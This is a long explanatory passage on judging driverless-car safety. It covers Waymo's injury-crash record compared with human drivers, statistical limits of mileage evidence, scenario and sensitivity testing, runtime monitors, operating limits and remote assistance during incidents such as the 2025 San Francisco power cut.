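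The IIHS study's injury result is close to Waymo's 82%, but the underlying crash rates are very different. In San Francisco, the study's human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate for human drivers. The study averages the human rate over the whole urban area and adds nothing for unreported crashes. It also leaves out Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported, which helps explain why its rate for Waymo in San Francisco is 0.31 rather than 0.67. The reduction there is 76% by the IIHS method and 90% by Waymo's. Because such different methods both show a large reduction, the reduction is probably real, but its exact size depends on the method.

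Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed in driverless operation were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from every driverless operator. Someone was hurt in 14% of the driverless crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with a passenger, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash caused an injury.

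Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain the whole result. Jang's figures also describe what happens after a crash, so they do not reduce the difference in crash rates.

Most other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate comparable rates for them. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that safety claims have no common measure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the federal system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

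### How a good average can include a bad context

The crash comparison omits many of the failures behind Waymo's recalls. For example, a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to the total miles but not to the crash count. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about closed freeway lanes. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types, such as rear-end collisions and collisions with cyclists, but none records whether a police officer was directing traffic or the road was closed.

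Suppose a car meets a certain kind of road closure once in 100,000 miles and mishandles it one time in ten. In a million test miles, it would meet about ten of these closures and mishandle about one. There is a 37% chance that it would mishandle none, and the engineers might then never learn of the problem. A fleet of these cars driving 6 million miles a week would meet about 60 closures and mishandle about six.

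Suppose one in 100 of these failures injures someone. That would add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.68. Nobody could detect such a small change in the average. If human drivers mishandled the same closure only once in 1,000 times, the car would mishandle it 100 times as often as they do and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Similarly, in the *ContextShift* experiments, most of the loss on unfamiliar backgrounds remained even when detectors scored better on ordinary photographs.

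Engineers can apply the rule of three to encounters instead of miles. To show that the car mishandles fewer than one closure in 1,000, they need 3,000 closures without a failure. At one closure per 100,000 miles, that would take 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo's whole record through June 2026.

Even a common hazard can produce too few crashes to analyse reliably. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are consistent with a rate far below or far above the human one. Waymo's much larger record gives a clearer result, with 9 cyclist injury crashes compared with 65 for human drivers. As miles accumulate, similar comparisons will become possible for other common hazards long before they do for an unusual road closure.

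### Why frames and miles are not separate tests

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Consecutive camera images are not independent, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss her in the next.

A standard formula estimates how many independent images a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number taken of each pedestrian, and ρ measures how closely the results for the same pedestrian agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Suppose a detector misses no pedestrians in 3,000 images. If each image shows a different pedestrian in a different place, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if the images show 15 pedestrians 200 times each, and ρ is 0.9, they provide about as much information as 17 independent images, and the 95% upper limit on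 the miss rate is about 18%.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that driving data can be clustered by route and weather, and that failures may be correlated. A hundred cars that pass the same well-marked roadworks on a dry day add many miles but little evidence about other roadworks. Engineers should therefore count distinct sites and conditions as well as miles.

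### New software and fixed cases

The mileage argument also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, points this out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, although he defends the RAND calculation. A driverless car's software changes often, and a new release can introduce a fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses.

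Waymo's comparison combines miles from all its releases. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles through the end of March 2026, so about four-fifths of the miles through June were driven before April. The company defends combining them by saying that smaller samples would weaken the statistics and that it assesses each release separately before using it on the road.

The miles driven on a single release can establish more about injury crashes than about fatal ones. In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a release used for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. Over that distance, we would expect 16 injury crashes at Waymo's past rate and 90 at the human rate, so a return to the human level would be obvious. But even if there were no fatal crashes, that would only rule out fatal crash rates above 12.5 per 100 million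 miles, which is more than five times the human rate in the IIHS study.

Discarding all earlier evidence after each update would be wasteful, since most of the software may be unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the common practice of keeping either all the old evidence or none of it. It proposes a cautious Bayesian method that combines old evidence with new, so engineers need fewer new miles. The same problem arises when the surroundings change, as when a car tested in summer has to drive in the darker winter months. The method can help only if engineers have good reason to think the car's old and new failure rates are related, which is harder to justify after they retrain a network.

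After fixing the known failures, engineers still don't know how many other kinds remain. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method, can roughly estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a fleet has had 40 failures of 25 kinds, and 18 of those kinds have happened only once, the chance of a new kind is about 18/40, or 45%. Even if engineers fixed all 25 kinds perfectly, the fleet would still fail nearly half as often as before.

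A software fix for one failure may not prevent similar ones. Engineers usually replay the recorded failure with the new software and check that the car now behaves correctly. But they chose the fix to pass that test, so a pass is weak evidence that the car will handle, for example, another lane closure with the cones placed differently. Waymo's cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes after the company had updated the software to prevent this.

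### Scenario tests and simulation

In a scenario test, engineers set up a chosen situation on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it to occur. If a car handles 300 varied road closures without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate at such closures below 1%. In the example above, a car would have to drive 30 million miles to meet 300 closures on the road.

To turn test results into a failure rate for the road, engineers have to combine them:

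failures per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + u

Each f is how often a situation occurs per mile, and each p is the chance that the car mishandles it. The last term, u, covers failures in situations not on the list. If closures occur once in 100,000 miles and the car mishandles fewer than 1% of them, they contribute less than 0.1 failures per million miles. Scenario tests measure only p. Engineers need road data for f, and testing the listed situations cannot measure u, however many tests they run. The test closures must also vary as real ones do, because 300 runs past the same row of cones provide little more information than one. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that this kind of testing needs a firmer statistical basis.

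Researchers can simulate crashes that would be too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the collision, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Simulating these fatal crashes provides useful evidence about a type of crash that Waymo has too few road miles to measure. The evidence depends on the simulated sensors and road users behaving like real ones. The choice of crashes also favours the software, since human drivers cause many fatal crashes by speeding or driving drunk, which the software does not do. Crashes that people caused also cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make, such as the Cruise taxi pulling over with a woman trapped underneath.

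### NIST's sensitivity study

A sensitivity test changes conditions step by step to find which ones make a system fail. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on stop sign detection at NIST, described in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*.

In the CARLA simulator, a car approached the sign on a straight road at 30 mph. The researchers ran five general-purpose detectors on the camera images and averaged their confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was too close to stop, and then stay at or above that level. They calculated the stopping distance by adding the reaction and braking distances, as for the warehouse robot. With a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet.

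The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four arrangements of the scene: a clear view of the sign, an ambulance blocking a little of it, an ambulance blocking more of it, and a fire engine behind the sign as camouflage. This made 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. A second set of 1,056 scenes used altered signs, harsher weather and more obstacles.

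Many scenes caused no trouble. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the largest effects, but a partly blocked sign could cause a failure even in clear weather. When an ambulance blocked part of the sign, the average score was almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within about 14 metres. In another clear scene, where the researchers changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast, the score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car drove closer, then rose and fell again.

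The researchers also measured how much the five detectors disagreed. Wide disagreement often accompanied poor detection, but sometimes all five agreed because they had all missed the sign, so agreement alone does not show that the detectors are right.

The team then had a person drive a real car twice towards someone standing in front of a sign. At 10 mph, the score passed 0.75 about 28 metres away, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the car reached its stopping distance. At 25 mph, the score stayed near zero until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 metres. Two runs are enough to confirm that such failures happen outside a simulator, but too few to show how often they happen.

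Even the 2,028 simulated scenes do not give a failure rate for real roads. The researchers chose them to cover a range of conditions, so a foggy night with an ambulance in front of the sign counts as much as a clear afternoon. CARLA's images are not photorealistic and lack the blur of a fast-moving camera. The researchers also used the dry-road stopping distance in every scene, so the test was too easy in heavy rain. But a driverless car also has lidar, a map and a tracker, any of which might make up for a late detection.

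The study is most useful for finding triggering conditions, which engineers can then test on a complete car. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because adding five conditions with three levels each would multiply the 972 scenes by 243, to about 236,000. The researchers suggest sampling at random or concentrating on the conditions that have already caused failures. The second approach finds more failures for the same effort, but it can miss a weakness in conditions that nobody suspected.

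### Two readings of Waymo's record

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly failed in situations that most drivers would recognise, such as a lane closed by cones. The injury rate is low despite these failures because the situations are rare and most of the failures have hurt nobody.

The injury record is the better evidence on whether Waymo's cars reduce harm on the city streets where they already drive. Two very different methods found a reduction of about 80%, and a few closed-lane entries without injuries do not change that. The record is poor evidence on whether the cars can handle freeway roadworks, because it excludes freeways and failures that don't end in a crash. In line with this, the California DMV's order stopped freeway driving but let the city service continue.

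The repeated failures are evidence against the claim that Waymo had fixed the problem, but they do not prove that its cars are worse than people in those situations. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses, and nobody has published a human rate per closure or per bus to compare with Waymo's.

As a fleet grows, both its benefits and its failures increase. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, even though the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. If the fleet doubled and the software stayed the same, the cars would prevent about twice as many injuries and mishandle about twice as many road closures.

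## Monitors, operating limits and remote help

Testing cannot reveal every situation a robot will mishandle, so companies add safeguards that work while the robot is running. Some are runtime monitors, separate components that watch the system and restrict or stop it. Others keep the robot away from difficult situations or let it request help from a person.

| Safeguard | What it receives | What it can do |
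|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | Distance measurements and the planned path | Stop the car |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Camera images or lidar points | Raise an alarm |
| Reasoning layer | Detected objects or a description of the scene | Correct an error or add a warning |
| Operating limit | Maps, forecasts and reports from the road | Keep the car away |
| Remote assistant | A question from the car | Answer it |

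### A simple checker for complex software

An independent checker is a simple program that can override a complicated one. This arrangement is called Simplex. Engineers can verify the checker because it is small, so the other program can be as complex as the task requires. A warehouse robot's safety scanner does the same job as the checker.

*Perception Simplex* (2022) applied the idea to driverless cars. Its checker detects obstacles from the geometry of lidar measurements, without a trained network, and does not identify what they are. If the learned software misses an obstacle that the car might hit, the checker stops the car and abandons the trip.

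For this kind of checker, researchers can prove that it will detect any object at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The proof then covers a person 1.7 metres tall up to 80 metres away, but covers someone lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only up to 10 metres away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car could stop for the standing person from 32 metres per second (72 mph), but for the person on the ground only from about 9 metres per second (21 mph).

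The original checker treated everything in view as being in the car's lane, which caused needless braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gave the checker the lane boundaries that the learned software had detected. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further to the side.

Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on a learned one. Bansal and colleagues proved that the protection against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection is correct and doesn't depend on obstacle detection. If both lane and obstacle detection fail, the new checker is less useful than the old one. For example, if each fault has a 50% chance of passing to the next component, the chance of a dangerous action is 75% with no checker, 50% with the old one and 62.5% with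 the new one.

The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, so its guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the lane. The main tests took place in a simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic.

A checker like this is good at preventing collisions with obstacles but poor at detecting that a lane is closed. When a car approaches a gap between two cones, the lidar correctly measures open road beyond them. To intervene, the checker would have to recognise that the row of cones closes the lane, which the main software failed to do. Engineers could add a second learned detector for closures, but the checker would then be harder to verify, and the new detector might fail in the same situations as the first.

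Waymo says the layer that checks its cars' planned paths is based on AI, so it is not the simple, provable component that the Simplex design calls for. Waymo had described this layer by December 2025, so the cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 presumably had it. The company has not explained why the layer did not stop them.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another kind of monitor tries to detect when the input is unlike the training data. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, made one such method fast enough to process 75 images a second on a computer that fits in a vehicle. It works in four steps:

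1. It divides the image into small patches, and a trained network converts each patch into a list of numbers.
2. For each of 19 familiar categories, such as road, car or person, it measures how strongly the patch resembles the category and how far it is from the nearest of 1,000 stored patterns.
3. It converts these two measurements into a typicality F between 0 and 1. An F of 0.3 for "road" means that the patch is at least as typical as 30% of the ordinary road patches.
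4. It takes the highest F across all the categories and subtracts it from 1 to get the anomaly score.

Suppose a patch of worn asphalt has an F of 0.3 for road and almost zero for everything else, so its score is 0.7. A patch showing a fallen ladder has a highest F of 0.02 across all categories, so its score is 0.98. With a threshold of 0.95, the monitor flags only the ladder.

The researchers tested the method on 1,203 images of small obstacles on roads. With the threshold set to flag 95% of obstacle pixels, the method also flagged 1.8% of the ordinary pixels on the road and pavement. Across the whole image, including buildings, trees and sky, it flagged 70.5% of ordinary pixels. The usual test counts only the road area, so it greatly understates the false alarms in a car that processed the full image. A car could ignore alarms outside that area, but it would first have to determine where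 the road is.

Results from lidar are also poor. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 driving scenes in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow and at night, some with unfamiliar objects such as office chairs, ladders and shopping carts. They compared 26 combinations of network and scoring method. At a threshold that caught 95% of the lidar points on unfamiliar objects, the best combination wrongly flagged 32.7% of the familiar points as unfamiliar, and the others flagged between 46% and 100%. Adding cameras did not consistently help.

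A company has to choose a threshold before it knows what the car will meet. Yan and colleagues simulated this by setting the threshold on one group of scenes and applying it unchanged to another. The best method then labelled so many familiar points "unknown" that its average overlap with the correct labels fell from 41% to 23%. The test used single scans, and a tracker that compares several scans could remove some of the false alarms.

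Even a perfect detector of strange objects might miss faults that depend on context. For example, a person and a motorway are both familiar, and only the combination is unusual, so a method that compares each patch with known categories may find nothing wrong.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained instead to predict when the detector will miss people. It compares the detector's internal description of an image with one from a larger, general-purpose network. Both descriptions are vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The monitor rejects any image that scores below 0.843, a threshold the researchers chose to give 5% false alarms.

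The detection rate for people was 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Three methods that look for unfamiliar images reached only about 65%, which suggests that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to whether a detector has missed someone. However, the monitor improves the rate by discarding images, not by finding the missing people, and a moving car still has to do something when its monitor rejects an image. The researchers used general photographs, so the figures may not apply to driving.

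### A hundred needless stops

Suppose a car meets a certain hazard once in 100,000 miles, and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 miles. Even if the monitor catches every hazard, the car stops needlessly 100 times for each useful stop. A fleet driving 6 million miles a week would make 60 useful stops and 6,000 needless ones.

One false alarm per 1,000 miles is already a demanding target. At 25 mph, a car takes 40 hours to drive that far, and a camera recording ten images a second produces 1.44 million in that time. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of images would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

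Engineers can reduce false reactions by requiring several alarms in a row before the car responds, but this delays its response. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) formalises this trade-off. Its monitor tracks errors in a car's predictions of other road users' movements and tries to detect when the pattern of errors changes. A stricter limit on false alarms generally means a longer delay in detecting a real change. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres in each half-second of delay. Uber made a similar trade-off in its test cars when it delayed emergency braking by a second because of false alarms.

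The acceptable ratio depends on what the car does when the alarm sounds. A hundred brief, gentle slowdowns may be acceptable if they prevent one collision, but a hundred emergency stops on a freeway could cause more crashes than they prevent. It therefore makes sense for the car to slow down on weak evidence and stop only on strong evidence. Slowing down helps when there is an object in the road, but it will not keep a car out of a closed lane unless the extra time lets the car recognise the closure.

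### Rules and language models as a second opinion

A reasoning layer is meant to supply the missing context. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents rules that use the behaviour of surrounding traffic to infer what a car's cameras have missed. If a group of vehicles is crossing in front of the car, the light facing the car is probably red. If several vehicles change lanes at the same place with no junction nearby, something is probably blocking the road. When the rules and the trained network disagreed, the system followed the rules.

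They tested this in the CARLA simulator with 100 or 200 other vehicles. Across eight recordings, adding the rules raised the accuracy of red-light detection from a range of 24–76% to a range of 41–85%. The network alone was a weak baseline, though, because its accuracy was below 50% in five of the eight recordings, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

For stopped vehicles blocking the road, accuracy rose to 100%, from between 23% and 93%. But every frame in these recordings contained an obstacle, and a group of vehicles was always changing lanes to avoid it. The researchers also scored the rules only on frames where they applied. A program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%, so the result provides no evidence about false alarms.

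A harder test used animals that the network had never seen in training. The system applied the rules only when the network's output was uncertain, to save computing time. The system detected the animals in 29% of cases in one simulated town and 33% in another, with no false alarms, while the network alone detected none. The network's overall accuracy was still at least 93%, because few frames contained an animal.

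The rules need other traffic, so they are little help on an empty road. They also depend on other drivers being right. In the January 2026 school-bus incident in Austin, a rule based on the behavior of the drivers passing the bus would have produced the same wrong answer as the remote assistant.

A vision-language model can use a wider range of clues. Waymo, for example, uses one to help interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash scene. The company says such models are too slow for real-time control and don't judge space well enough on their own, so their output serves as hints for the faster software. This works better for a closure signposted well in advance than for a person stepping into the road. If a model took two seconds to respond, a car at freeway speed would travel 60 metres in that time.

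Such a model may also leave out a hazard that nobody asked about. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 36 written driving scenes, each with a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. When asked to report all hazards, the models mentioned the separate hazard almost every time. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, they mentioned it in 58% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. When told to report only that vehicle, they mentioned the hazard in 8% to 33%.

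The strictest instruction was nearly an order to leave out the hazard, so the models omitted it partly because they were following instructions. Shin replies that real systems also receive narrow tasks, and that a model can complete such a task correctly without mentioning a danger. The scenes were given as text that already described the hazard, so the experiment does not show whether a model would notice the child in a camera image.

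Shin's remedy is a second model that reads the original description and the first model's report and looks for important omissions. In 24 radiology cases, it recovered every finding the first model had omitted. In 24 similar cases with nothing to find, it raised three false alerts. Shin did not test this remedy on driving, but at the same rate, a car that consulted the second model once a minute would get a false alert about every eight minutes.

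### Removing the context

If a robot handles a situation badly, its owner can keep it out of that situation. A warehouse owner can fence off an area. A robotaxi company can delete a road from its cars' routing map, set a rainfall limit, or route cars around a parade. The car doesn't have to handle the situation because it should never encounter it. Waymo's restrictions on flooded roads and freeways worked this way, and they took effect much sooner than a new detector could have.

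Enforcing an operating limit requires knowing where the difficult conditions are. A map can permanently exclude a freeway, but flooded areas change with the rain. On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. By then, one of its cars had blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another had stopped in floodwater on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The cars had apparently avoided driving through deep water, but they had entered an area where they could not continue.

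The following week, the company acted earlier, pausing the service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast. It did not say when the service would resume (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). The pause kept its cars off flooded streets but also cancelled journeys on dry ones.

Relying on forecasts leads to some unnecessary pauses in service. Suppose a city has heavy rain on 30 days a year and serious flooding on three of them. A company that pauses on all 30 days gives up 27 days of service it could have provided. If it waits for reports of flooding, it keeps those days, but some cars will already be on the affected streets. A pause also leaves riders without the service when the weather is worst, and some of them will drive instead. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in ordinary rain, a broad pause could lead to more injuries than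 a narrow one.

Operating limits can also fail. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after the company had updated its software to deal with flooding. A limit also avoids a situation without solving it, so the cars gain no driverless experience of it. Before lifting the limit, the company needs evidence from other sources, such as test drivers, closed tracks or simulation.

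### Asking a person

A remote assistant can supply context that the software lacks. Waymo's assistants generally respond to requests from the car, which keeps control of its own steering and brakes. Some other companies let staff steer, and a Coco Robotics operator drove a delivery robot into a bus shelter while doing so. An assistant may recognise an unusual scene at once but can still be wrong, as in Austin. Assistants also need a working connection and time to look, so they cannot prevent a collision that is a second away.

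The number of assistants also limits remote help. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. If the rate rises to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, the queue holds 200 requests, and a new one waits ten minutes for an assistant.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a person provides this confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited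 so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's account does not include how many cars stopped or for how long. Fast Company later examined public records, and according to GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of its findings, *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times on the day of the outage. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times.

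The confirmation requests were a sensible precaution when Waymo had few cars. A small remote team can be enough if cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them request it at once. These requests have a common cause, as sensor failures do when the same condition makes two sensors miss a pedestrian.

The cars already had the right rule for a dark signal but did not know why the signal was dark. Checking is reasonable when one signal is dark, because the lamp may be broken or the detector may be wrong. If every signal in the district is dark, a power cut explains them all, and one answer could serve the whole fleet. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross with less hesitation. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check, so the information has to be up to date, especially when power returns to some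 streets before others.

Reducing the number of requests cars send to remote staff may not clear a jam that has already formed. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

### When stopping is dangerous

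Most of these safeguards slow or stop the car, whether the checker finds an obstacle, the monitor raises an alarm or the remote assistant doesn't answer. Whether that is safe on a public road depends on where the car is and who needs to get past.

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Waiting in a queue is normally harmless, but a car that waits too long can run out of power and block the road.

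In November 2026, a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in San Diego as the crossing gates came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report, says the two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a gate. Nobody was hurt. The transit agency is investigating why the car stopped there.

Cruise's taxi made the opposite mistake when it pulled over with a woman trapped underneath. No single fallback would have been right in both cases, so the system needs to detect whether the car is on a railway and whether a person may be underneath it before it selects whether to keep moving.

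Some of this knowledge is easy to supply in advance. The car's map can mark railway crossings, fire station exits and narrow streets as places where it must not stop. The car can wait before the tracks until there is enough room on the far side. This rule works even if the software cannot identify why the traffic ahead has stopped, but it does not help a car that breaks down halfway across.
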